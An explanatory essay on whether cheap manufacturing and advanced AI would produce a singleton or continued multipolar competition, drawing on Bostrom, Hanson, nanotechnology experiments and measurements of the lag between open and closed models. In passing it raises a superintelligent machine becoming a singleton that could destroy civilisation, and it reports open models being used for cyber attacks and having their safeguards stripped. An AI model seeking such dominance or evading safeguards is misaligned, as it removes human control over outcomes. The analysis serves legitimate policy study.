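# Would wide access to transformative technology produce a stable singleton or lasting competition?

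## What is a singleton, and what else could follow from wide access?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) took the term from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, in *What is a Singleton?* The idea often comes up in discussions of technologies that would make nearly everything, including weapons, far cheaper to produce. If many governments, firms or individuals had such a technology, one of them might use it to dominate the rest, or all of them might accept a common authority because they feared the weapons. They might also keep competing indefinitely or destroy one another. Any answer depends on how one defines a singleton, access and stability.

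### One agency at the top

In Bostrom's definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

A singleton doesn't have to be a state. It could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, but also a superintelligent machine so powerful that no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom also gives the example of a moral code that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough people follow the code and can check on one another well enough, outsiders lose so much that it is in their interest to join, and the code spreads to everyone. If it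 also prescribes enough to make world society pursue goals in a coordinated way, it is a singleton, even though nobody governs. In the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term, Pablo loosely describes the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent.

A singleton could still contain many independent groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A machine singleton might do so little beyond guaranteeing security that people would hardly notice it in daily life.

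In Bostrom's account, all these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who held back alone would lose out. His main example is arms races, which are expensive even when no war follows. He adds a future race to colonise space, which would use up resources that all could have shared, and evolutionary competition that might push populations towards forms of life nobody would choose. He also hopes that a singleton would prevent extreme inequality, in which one state or group gains a decisive technological lead and takes most of the world's resources. But he points out that the leading group might itself become a singleton, so this protection works only if a fairer singleton already exists.

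He also sees disadvantages. Some singletons would need extra layers of bureaucracy, and trying to create one by force would be dangerous while others could still resist. His main worry is that a singleton might turn out bad, with no outside society left to correct it.

### A test for telling orders apart

Bostrom's definition is broad enough that two people could disagree about whether the same world has a singleton. A more practical test is whether one agency, however composed, can settle any dispute among the strongest actors and enforce the result. The test concerns the strongest actors because almost any international order can discipline the weak.

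A world state counts as a singleton if it commands more force than any of its parts. A body called a "world federation" whose members kept their own nuclear arsenals would fail this test the first time a large member refused an order and nobody dared to force it to comply.

The United Nations Security Council is not a singleton, because its rules let any one of its five permanent members block a decision. *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026) explains that a resolution is defeated if China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States votes against it. In September 2026 the United States proposed to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran. *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the proposal failed with 11 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. When the five permanent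 members agree, the Council can put great pressure on a smaller country, but it cannot overrule any of the five. A singleton can be run by a committee, so the Council would come close to being one if the five bound themselves to accept majority decisions and the majority had the means to enforce them.

Two superpowers that deter each other with nuclear weapons are also not a singleton, even if they never fight. Each can destroy the other, so neither can impose a settlement, and their disputes end in a bargain or remain unresolved. Peace is therefore not evidence of a singleton. This is a multipolar order, in which two or more powers persist and none can impose its will on all the others. International relations scholars call the absence of any authority above the powers "anarchy", which in their usage does not imply disorder.

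### Two technologies that would make production cheap

Atomically precise manufacturing, or APM, is a proposed technology for building large objects by placing molecules under programmed control. Eric Drexler, its best-known advocate, envisages "nanofactories" the size of a desktop machine or larger. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), a review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes a factory that would take in molecules made of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Arrays of tiny devices would guide the molecules into position according to a data file, much as a 3D printer does. Drexler calculated that such systems could assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, and that a production system could double its own capital stock in the same time. Eight doublings fit into a day, so one factory could become 256 if materials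 and energy kept up. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Phoenix (2003) presented a design that he argued should be able to duplicate itself. Open Philanthropy expected APM to cut costs radically, and also to let people produce new weapons quickly, cheaply and in quantity from a very small industrial base. No such factory exists, and Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus that one could be built.

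Advanced AI would lower the cost of intellectual work such as writing software, designing machines, planning and research. Unlike APM, it already exists in part. Training a leading model is very expensive, but after that, each extra copy costs only the chips and electricity needed to run it. A country or firm with enough hardware could therefore put a very large number of capable AI workers on a problem without raising or educating anyone. The effect on physical goods is less direct, because making them still requires factories, mines and power stations, though AI might help to build and run those too. Unlike a nanofactory, AI might itself become a competitor, and one of Bostrom's possible singletons is a machine.

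### Three kinds of access

"Everyone has access to nanotechnology" could describe three very different worlds.

People might have access only to the technology's products. They would buy cheap medicines, solar panels or computers, while a few owners of the machines that make them would decide what to make and whom to supply. Such a world could be rich even though those owners held all the power that comes from production.

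Wide access could also mean access to a restricted machine. A household nanofactory could make thousands of things but refuse to make weapons or parts for another nanofactory, and its maker might be able to switch it off remotely. The nearest equivalent in AI is a model that runs on its developer's computers. Customers can use it for almost anything, but the developer can block certain requests or close an account. This kind of control spreads the benefits widely but leaves someone with a veto, and the resulting order depends heavily on who holds it.

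The remaining possibility is an unrestricted machine that can copy itself. Whoever has one can soon have many and give them away without further permission from the inventor. An open-weight AI model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, only partly fits this description. Anyone can copy and alter the files, but running them requires chips, which the model does not make. A nanofactory that built complete nanofactories would need only feedstock, energy and instructions to make more.

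The distinction between restricted and unrestricted machines depends on how secure the restrictions are. If a single owner defeats the restrictions on a machine that can physically reproduce, that owner can supply unrestricted copies to everyone else. If an argument about wide access doesn't specify the kind of access, it can shift from cheap goods for all to weapons factories for all without anyone noticing.

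### What might follow

Six outcomes cover most of what could happen.

| Outcome | What it would look like | Could one agency settle any dispute among the strongest? |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton by conquest or outgrowth | One actor defeats or disarms its rivals, or its economy grows so far past theirs that they can no longer resist | Yes |
| Singleton by agreement | The leading powers create a common authority and give up the means to defy it | Yes |
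| Stable multipolar order | Several powers persist, and the arrangement among them survives crises | No |
| Unstable competition | Several powers persist for now, but arms races, wars or sudden leads keep upsetting the balance | No |
| Catastrophe | War, accident or an attack by a small group kills much of humanity or wrecks civilisation | Probably not |
| Mixed order | States and firms compete over most things, while a central body controls a few dangers, such as self-copying weapons | Only where those dangers are concerned |

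The boundaries between these outcomes are blurred. Unstable competition is less an end state than a condition that could lead to any of the others. A catastrophe and a singleton can also coincide. Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues note in *Singleton*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, that a singleton might obliterate civilisation on coming to power. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara, defines a multipolar scenario as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world, which would include both a flourishing balance of power and a ruinous war.

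The mixed order is the hardest to classify. Suppose an international body inspects every nanofactory and destroys any that can make weapons. If the body can do this to the most powerful state against that state's will, it has something very like Bostrom's first power, and the world has a thin singleton, even if states keep control of trade, taxes and culture. If the inspections happen only because the great powers consent, the order is still multipolar and the body is a treaty organisation with a strong mandate. Both orders could have the same rules, so the difference would become visible only if a great power refused to comply.

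### Stable does not mean good

An order is stable if its basic pattern returns after shocks such as a ruler's death, an economic crash, a new weapon or a border war. A stable order can therefore contain a great deal of change. A world republic might elect a new government every few years, and powers in a multipolar order might rise and fall, as long as none came to dominate the rest. Survival alone doesn't show that an order is stable. Two nuclear powers that have gone fifty years without a war may have a robust arrangement, or they may not have met the crisis that would have broken it.

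A system can also be stable against one kind of shock but not another. An empire might survive revolts and still fall apart over a disputed succession. A balance of power that has lasted through many slow changes might not survive one state doubling its industry in a month.

Whether stability is desirable depends on what it preserves. Bostrom observes that when one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, several processes limit the damage: competitors overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, some of its people leave, it picks up inventions made abroad, and the example of happier countries encourages reform or revolution. None of these would operate if the whole world were a bad singleton, and the more reliably that singleton recovered from shocks, the worse its subjects' prospects would be. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies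 within itself as insurance, but that helps only if the singleton is good. Multipolar orders are not necessarily good either, since a balance among several tyrannies could also recover from shocks.

### The singleton hypothesis and the long trend

The singleton hypothesis is the claim that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom treats it as an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". The hypothesis does not specify when or how a singleton would form, or whether it would be good or bad.

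Bostrom's main historical argument is that humans have organised on increasingly large scales. They have lived in hunter-gatherer bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and lately they have added regional alliances and international institutions. If this trend continues, it would lead to one organisation for the whole world. Bostrom adds that better surveillance, communications and AI might make a singleton easier to create, and that a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology might give one agency a decisive lead. A terrible war might also create demand for a singleton, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. He allows that some technologies, such as cryptography, could make a singleton less likely.

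The political scientist Rein Taagepera has measured the trend. In *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) he counted not the raw number of states but an "effective number", which gives large ones more weight:

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

Here A is the world's land area without Antarctica and Aᵢ is the area of each polity. If four states held 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land, N would be 3.0, as if three equal states shared it. By this measure the world went from perhaps a million political units 5,000 years ago to 24 in 1995. An exponential curve in which N halves roughly every 365 years fits the decline well (r² = 0.90). If extended, the curve reaches a single polity around the year 3800.

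The trend is real, but it is a poor guide to this question, partly because it is extremely slow and forecasts based on it range over millennia. Taagepera cites earlier projections of a world state around 2200 or 2300, while his own curve for population, rather than area, gives 4300. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead*, moved the combined estimate to about 4600 and warned that even if the average trend holds, the immediate future is very uncertain.

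The recent trend has also been away from consolidation. The effective number by area reached its low of 9 in 1925, when the British Empire was at its peak, and has risen since as empires broke up. The United Nations had 51 founding members in 1945 and has 193 members today, according to its *UN Member States on the Record*. In a review of Taagepera and Nemčok's book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch points to the norm against conquest that took hold after the Second World War. He observes that no big state has gained much territory since then, apart from a handful of mergers, and he thinks further splits are more likely than large expansions. A few decades are a small part of a 5,000-year series, and earlier reversals did not last. But extrapolating the long-run trend in 1925 would have given a badly wrong forecast for the following century.

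The causes of past growth may also stop working before all states merge into one. Taagepera notes that record-breaking empires often grew by absorbing steppe, desert and tundra, and hardly any unclaimed land is left. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* points out that each leading power used to be larger, relative to the whole system, than the one before it, but that no existing state is big enough to continue the series after the United States. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* sorts theories of why states grew at all into those that stress the benefits of organisation and those that stress success in war. Both motives could weaken before the last merger, because treaties can deliver many of the benefits without a common government, and a union of everybody has no outside enemy to hold it together.

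Finally, the curve measures territory, whereas a singleton depends on who can enforce a decision on whom. One power could gain that ability while 193 states still formally existed, and a state covering all the land on Earth could lack it if its provinces were able to defy the central government. Large polities have also tended to break up. Taagepera found that the median one kept more than half its peak size for only 130 years, a figure that had not changed in five millennia. The curve also assumes a constant rate of change over thousands of years, so it doesn't account for a machine that doubles in three hours.

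## What has to be true of cheap production for it to change who holds power?

A factory that doubles in three hours is the extreme case of cheap production, and a great deal could change before anyone built one. *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, by the economist Robin Hanson, lists five assumptions, each added to the ones before it, that lead from ordinary industry to a factory that copies itself. Hanson took no side on whether radical nanotechnology is feasible, but he thought the milder stages more likely than the radical ones. The stages would give power to different people, and only the last would give a sudden advantage to whoever reached it first.

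### From precise atoms to a factory at home

Hanson's mildest scenario, atomic precision, assumes only that manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them. That might bring smaller and cheaper computers, better sensors and tiny medical implants. The general costs of production would remain, because factories would still need workers, specialised machines and transport. The gains would go to the makers of particular products. A state might get better surveillance equipment before its rivals, but that kind of advantage is ordinary and usually temporary.

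In the next scenario, general-purpose plants displace most specialised ones. Hanson compares them to computers, which displaced most special-purpose signal processors even though those processors gave the same results faster and with less energy. Computers won because mass production made them cheap, and because programming one was usually easier than designing a new device. General plants would likewise have to save more on design and retooling than they waste in time, energy and materials. Generality is a matter of degree, and a plant that made most kinds of mattress would already count as fairly general. Labour, transport, materials and energy would still cost money, but a country that could buy general plants would depend less on foreign makers of specialised parts, who would lose leverage.

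General plants may not need atomic precision. The Vanguard USA's *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a fast relay* describes a Californian startup that says it can build tiny machines with moving parts directly from code, without moulds or masks. The machines' smallest features measure a few microns, or thousands of atoms across. The performance figures are the company's own, and The Vanguard USA had seen no independent tests.

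Hanson's third scenario, local production, puts small general manufacturing plants in or near people's homes. The plants would have to run almost without human help, even when something broke. The costs of manufacturing labour and transporting products would then mostly disappear. Households would still pay for energy, materials, waste disposal and rent on the plant. Somebody would also have to pay for design, setting up plants, complying with regulations, and marketing, by which Hanson means people learning what products exist and how good they are.

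Hanson thinks that at this stage any company that owned the standards for home plants would hold "a commanding position in the economy", as he thought Intel and Microsoft did with personal computers. Designers would write their files for the format that most plants accepted, and buyers would want plants that accepted most designs, so leaving the standard would hurt both. The owner could charge each side or block products it disliked, so one company could decide what home plants were allowed to make even if everyone had one.

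Owning the standard would give a company a lot of power, but far less than a singleton has. Intel and Microsoft never governed anybody, and courts could fine them or break them up. The owner's home government might seize the standard or dictate its terms, and the power would then pass to that government. Other great powers would have strong reasons to build their own standard, or adopt an open one, before a foreign company could shut down their industry. If they did, each bloc might have its own dominant standard owner. The standard would give one agency a hold over the strongest actors only if those other powers failed to do this.

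In the fourth scenario, over-capacity, plants become so fast and cheap that they usually sit idle, as home computers do. The cost of using a plant also almost disappears. Each extra product costs little more than its materials, energy and waste disposal, plus some marketing and regulation, while the fixed costs of design, marketing and regulation make up most of the total. Hanson compares this with software and music, where the first copy is expensive and the rest cost almost nothing. Power would shift towards the owners of designs. He suggests that they might sell a few "lifestyle packages", each taking most of a household's income in return for the right to make a wide range of clothes, furniture, food and cars. The sellers would have to coordinate or merge, and stop customers from sharing files. Their power would therefore depend on someone enforcing property rights in designs. A government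 that refused to enforce them could give its people much cheaper goods, at least until the supply of new designs ran out.

### Why self-reproduction is different

In the last scenario, a plant can also copy itself in much less than a year. Hanson says this could give the first commercial or military power to achieve it a cost advantage large and sudden enough to be destabilising. His 2003 abstract, *Social Implications of Nanotech*, had tied the advantage to the cost of production just beforehand and the time a plant takes to copy itself. The full paper adds the leader's head start and the supply of product designs that could exploit the lower cost.

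Copying time and head start work together. If every plant copies itself once in a time T, and the leader is ahead by a time L, one plant becomes

N = 2^(L/T)

plants before the follower has its first. With a lead of 30 days and a copying time of a month, the leader has two plants. If copying takes a week, it has about 20, and if copying takes a day, about a billion. Long before a billion, the leader would run short of materials, energy or space, so the formula describes the early growth and says nothing about the ceiling. It does show why a lead that would mean little in car making could be decisive here.

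The advantage of owning a plant that copies itself depends on how cheaply rivals can already produce. If the world has already reached over-capacity by some other route, and cheap plants sit idle everywhere, the self-copying plant saves its owner very little, since rivals can already make almost anything. In a world of ordinary factories, the same plant would let its owner produce at a tiny fraction of everyone else's cost. The slower and more even the approach to self-reproduction, the smaller the cost advantage when it arrives.

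The supply of designs also limits a leader. Even a billion plants would be of little use until someone had designed the drones, aircraft or medicines for them to make and found out whether the designs work. A government could do much of this in advance, though. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, describes a "design-ahead" approach in which engineers prepare designs before the machine exists. A government that did this in secret would have both a lead and designs ready to exploit it.

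### What people would still pay for

To see where the money would go, suppose a bicycle sells for $500 today, and a household could later make the same bicycle in a home plant that would otherwise sit idle.

| Cost | Bought today | Made at home |
|---|---:|---:|
| Manufacturing labour | $90 | $0 |
| Machinery | $60 | $1 |
| Materials | $80 | $4 |
| Energy | $15 | $12 |
| Transport and handling | $95 | $0 |
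| Land and floor space | $40 | $10 |
| Design rights | $30 | $30 |
| Marketing | $60 | $8 |
| Regulation and waste | $30 | $5 |
| **Total** | **$500** | **$70** |

Land, energy and design rights account for 17 per cent of the price today and 74 per cent afterwards. Their share rises, even though two of the three become cheaper in dollars, because nearly all the other costs disappear.

The result depends on assumptions that might fail. Shvydun, Bristot and Sato (2024), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, warn that the energy needed for APM could cancel much of the gain. If making the bicycle took ten times the energy listed in the table, it would cost $178, two-thirds of it for energy. Countries with cheap energy would then become the new industrial powers.

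Design rights are the least predictable cost, because their price depends on law and competition, not on any physical input. If people could copy a good design freely, the bicycle would cost $40. If one company owned every good design, it could charge $400, still undercut today's shops, and keep $360 of that, which could make it enormously rich across all the goods it controlled.

The remaining scarcities also affect states differently. Land and energy supplies stay where they are, so whoever can defend territory keeps a strong position. Designs can cross a border in seconds, which makes them valuable to own and hard to keep. Countries that mainly sell factory labour would lose most. Shvydun and colleagues fear that rich countries would develop APM first and poorer ones would become dependent on them or find no place in the new economy. Cheap production would then widen the gap between states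 without anyone intending to dominate.

### How far the same reasoning fits AI

The advanced AI equivalent of Hanson's plant is a general-purpose worker that is stored as a file and needs chips and electricity to run. His second scenario fits it best. One large model can translate, write software and summarise contracts, jobs that used to need separate programs. A specialised program may still do its job with less energy, as signal processors did, but nobody has to build a new one for each task.

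AI fits the idea of local production less closely. Some models can run on a user's own hardware, but the largest need data centres, so their users are more like customers than owners of a plant. The point about standards applies easily to AI, since a company that controlled the interface most businesses used for AI, or the chips everyone wrote software for, would have the kind of position Hanson describes.

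The parallel fails on over-capacity. Home computers sit idle because they are cheap, whereas the chips for leading AI systems are expensive and use a great deal of power. These inputs are already a serious constraint on AI. The Vanguard USA mentions that Emerald AI raised $150 million in August 2026 for software that eases the load of data centres on electricity grids.

Copying an AI's file takes almost no time, but each copy needs chips to run on, and those come from some of the most specialised factories in the world, the opposite of Hanson's general plants. How fast an AI can reproduce therefore depends on how long it takes to get more hardware, unless AI-controlled robots learn to build chip factories themselves.

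Hanson's other conditions still apply. The earlier cost is roughly what people charge for the same work, and it falls gradually if developers sell each improved model as they develop it. Useful work that is ready to delegate takes the place of a stock of product designs. A laboratory that suddenly gained a million researchers would still need experiments for them to run and equipment for those experiments.

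AI and APM are also complementary. APM would make fabrication cheap but leave design as a large cost. AI could make design cheap, but fabrication would still be difficult without APM. An owner of both would therefore face fewer limits than an owner of either alone. Each might also speed up the other. Shvydun and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better manufacturing gives AI more computing power and AI helps with the manufacturing.

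### Drexler's case and the objections to it

This leaves open whether the last scenario is physically possible. Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) makes the technical case for APM. Ribosomes in living cells already join small molecules into proteins with atomic precision, so some machinery of this kind can exist. Drexler proposed replacing biology's soft, wet machinery with stiff parts in a vacuum. These would place reactive molecules to within about a tenth of a nanometre, instead of letting them drift in a liquid.

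The factory would be fast because its devices would be small and numerous. Stiff parts that move tiny distances can repeat a motion very quickly, and Drexler calculated that one device could perform over a million operations a second. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so building it in Drexler's 10,000 seconds, at one atom per operation, would take about 5 × 10¹⁵ such devices.

Drexler claims less for APM than his critics sometimes suppose. He told Open Philanthropy that it does not include a universal assembler that could make any possible object, and he calls "atom by atom" an inaccurate popular description of how it would build things. His best-known critic, the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley, argued that mechanical control of chemistry would run into two problems. There would be no room to control all the atoms involved in a reaction ("fat fingers"), and a tool would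 not reliably release the fragment it carried ("sticky fingers"). Drexler replied that he had never proposed a separate finger for each atom.

Official reviews did not settle whether Drexler's proposed factories could work. In 2006, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences found no specific flaw in his calculations, but said nobody could reliably predict the factories' speed, error rates or energy efficiency. The Royal Society was more dismissive and reported no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that the machines were possible. Open Philanthropy points out that both reports cover the subject in only a few pages, and that the Royal Society seemed to be criticising an older version of the idea. The physicist Philip Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that only a limited range of materials would work, but this may not contradict Drexler, who discusses only a limited range. Moriarty's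 colleague Richard Jones doubted that biological components could lead to the hard machinery Drexler wants, but could not rule it out on technical grounds.

Ben Snodin's *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of APM, which makes these disputes easier to follow. "Core" APM is any system of atomically precise machinery that assembles small molecules into useful products, and ribosomes show that it is possible. "Complex" APM is the kind Drexler proposed, with stiff, fast machinery operating in a vacuum. Snodin gave it a 50 per cent chance of being feasible. "Consequential" APM would also make a wide range of excellent products for $1,000 per kilogram or less, and produce its own weight in products within three days. He put its chances at 5 to 25 per cent.

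At $1,000 per kilogram, a 12-kilogram bicycle would cost $12,000, so a technology could pass Snodin's test without changing ordinary manufacturing. Fighter aircraft, satellites and computer chips already cost more than $1,000 per kilogram. APM that barely passed the test might therefore change the military balance well before it made household furniture cheap.

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in a profile also called *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, says it is unclear whether the technology is fully feasible and whether it would be good or bad overall. It takes its probabilities from Snodin, so its agreement with him adds little evidence. Shvydun and colleagues, writing for a fellowship programme, complain that the literature dwells on extreme scenarios. They say that present-day APM consists of folded DNA structures (DNA origami), silicon devices and metal clusters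 with an exact number of atoms, and that the main barrier is scaling up from the microscopic to the visible. Their conclusion that APM already exists depends on a broader definition than Open Philanthropy's, which excludes DNA origami because it cannot make large objects by following a program.

### What experiments had shown by late 2026

The closest work to Drexler's proposal comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company whose work is funded by a banknote printer and the Canadian government. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface, and operators rarely know exactly which atoms are at the tip's end. CBN reverses this arrangement by moving a flat silicon chip, while tall molecules standing on the opposite surface act as both imaging tips and chemical tools.

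In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used this method to attach pairs of carbon atoms to chosen places on silicon at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the silicon to leave a reactive site, and took a protective iodine atom off the tool molecule. They then switched off the voltage and brought the surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to the silicon. As they drew the surfaces apart, the carbon broke away from the tool and stayed on the silicon. They made a pattern of 18 carbon atoms, and formed chains of four by bonding new carbon pairs onto ones already in place.

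The basic placement worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The four steps needed to build two chains side by side succeeded at rates between 84 and 97 per cent. If failures are independent and uncorrected, about 70 per cent of attempts at the eight-atom pattern would succeed at those rates, and a sequence of 100 steps at 93 per cent each would work about once in a thousand tries.

Better tools can make each atomic operation more likely to succeed. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one tool left carbon on bare silicon in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The team replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. After 163 successes, the true failure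 rate could still be nearly 2 per cent, far too high for a factory without error correction. The team did demonstrate a simple form of correction by finding and removing a stray silicon atom.

A 2026 essay on a cryonics website, *Mechanosynthesis*, argues that these results substantially support Drexler against Smalley. That seems right on the narrow point that, in these few reactions, the tools worked on the chosen atoms and then let go. But the results do not resolve the National Academy's doubts about the speed, errors and energy use of a whole factory. The essay lists reloading the tools, running many in parallel and independent replication as unsolved. Replication by outsiders is more important because Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, two of the most prominent advocates of molecular manufacturing, co-authored the research.

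Automation has also progressed, but on the easier task of moving individual molecules around on a surface without bonding them into a solid object. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that does this. According to Techno-Science's *Esta IA constrói um material, molécula por molécula*, it arranged 37 carbon monoxide molecules in a honeycomb on copper, using about 900 moves over more than 25 hours. Each move took about a minute, roughly 60 million times as long as Drexler's figure for a single device.

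Drexler prefers to start with biological materials and use them to build harder machinery, but *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that stability, scale and manufacturing still limit DNA origami. Researchers taking either route are still in Hanson's first scenario.

Snodin estimated in 2022 that the field had come perhaps a tenth of the way to advanced nanotechnology in 35 years. His median date for its arrival, if it is feasible, was 2110. He gave it a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, but only a 1 to 2 per cent chance of arriving by then and before AI that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Most of his early scenarios therefore seem to depend on AI coming first. He called these guesses rough and unstable, and they predate the CBN experiments.

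The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought that a sudden jump in dangerous abilities was very unlikely to surprise close observers of the field, unless a government ran a secret effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If they are right, rivals would have enough warning to start their own programmes, and whoever built the first self-copying factory would have a shorter lead. Automated research could shorten that warning considerably.

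## How widely would the technology spread?

Nobody has built a nanofactory, so the best evidence on how fast a transformative technology would spread comes from AI. The delay between the release of a leading closed model, whose parameters stay private, and the release of an open-weight model that matches it roughly measures how long a leader's abilities stay exclusive.

### The lag between closed and open models

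Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. It found that from January 2023 to October 2025, open models were on average three months behind the leading models, a gap of about seven points. From January to May 2026, they were four months and eight points behind, which is about the difference in score between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

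For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the last date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of its data, and counted the open model as level if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of them. This rule is lenient, and when Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the delay rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the previous November. On those scores alone it was at least five months behind, but the margins of error overlap so much that the lenient rule could count the two as level.

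Both versions probably understate the gap. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside providers, which can degrade their performance. Epoch also cannot score models with too few public results, and the leading laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

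A lag of this kind measures how long ago closed models reached a certain level, not how far ahead they are now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. GLM-5.2 scored 51, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

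Composite scores may also hide the abilities that matter most for power. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of leading open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that take an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as the best models of February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks. One requires 32 steps to attack a company's systems, an attack AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

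AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and because a model may stall for lack of either hacking skill or persistence. The networks also had no active defenders, but AISI may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It also warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen.

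Later results don't show the gap closing further. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable on cyber tasks than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cyber version of its index. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the gap was about seven months. These tests differ too much to establish a trend, but six months seems a better working estimate than three.

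The spread of open models depends on a few companies' willingness to publish them. GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek's models all come from China, and if their makers or the Chinese government ended the releases, everyone else would have to train, buy or steal an equivalent. Wide access would then stay at its existing level, because earlier releases would remain in circulation. AISI points out that people can remove the safeguards from an open model and pass on copies that nobody can monitor or withdraw.

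### The same model with a thousand times the hardware

Few actors have enough chips and electricity to run a great many copies of a model. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power of linked AI chips, in May 2025. China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world had about 10 per cent.

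Within the United States, a handful of companies do most of the building. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, while Segal puts the US government's budget for non-defence AI research at $3.3 billion in 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest data centre in operation, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling, Colossus 2 could power about 470,000 chips.

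Suppose that one actor has 500,000 chips, another has 500, and both have exactly the same model. If each chip can run two copies, the first actor has a million AI workers and the second has a thousand. The time a job takes is

T = s + W/n

where s is the number of days taken up by steps that nobody can speed up with more workers, W is the work that copies can share, measured in copy-days, and n is the number of copies.

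| Job | s (days) | W (copy-days) | With 1,000,000 copies | With 1,000 copies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search a vast body of software for flaws | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 day | 1,000 days |
| Design a new aircraft, with 30 days of tests | 30 | 1,000,000 | 31 days | 1,030 days |
| Improve an existing drone, with 30 days of tests | 30 | 10,000 | 30 days | 40 days |
| Write one attack program | 1 | 10 | 1 day | 1 day |

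On the first job, the smaller actor finishes almost three years after the larger one, even though their models are identical. A half-year lag in model quality looks small by comparison. The larger actor's advantage shrinks when a job requires slow physical tests or has little work that can be divided, and it disappears for a single attack program.

Reported costs support the last row. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. AISI estimated that one long run on its simulated networks cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An open model can therefore let almost anyone attempt a single act of sabotage, though it might not get past a well-equipped defender. Large research programmes are still limited to those with enough chips to run them.

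More efficient models won't necessarily narrow the gap between smaller and larger actors. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. But if each copy needs only a tenth of the hardware, an actor that could run 1,000 copies can now run 10,000, and one that could run a million can run ten million. The ratio is still a thousand to one, although the smaller actor can do things it couldn't do before.

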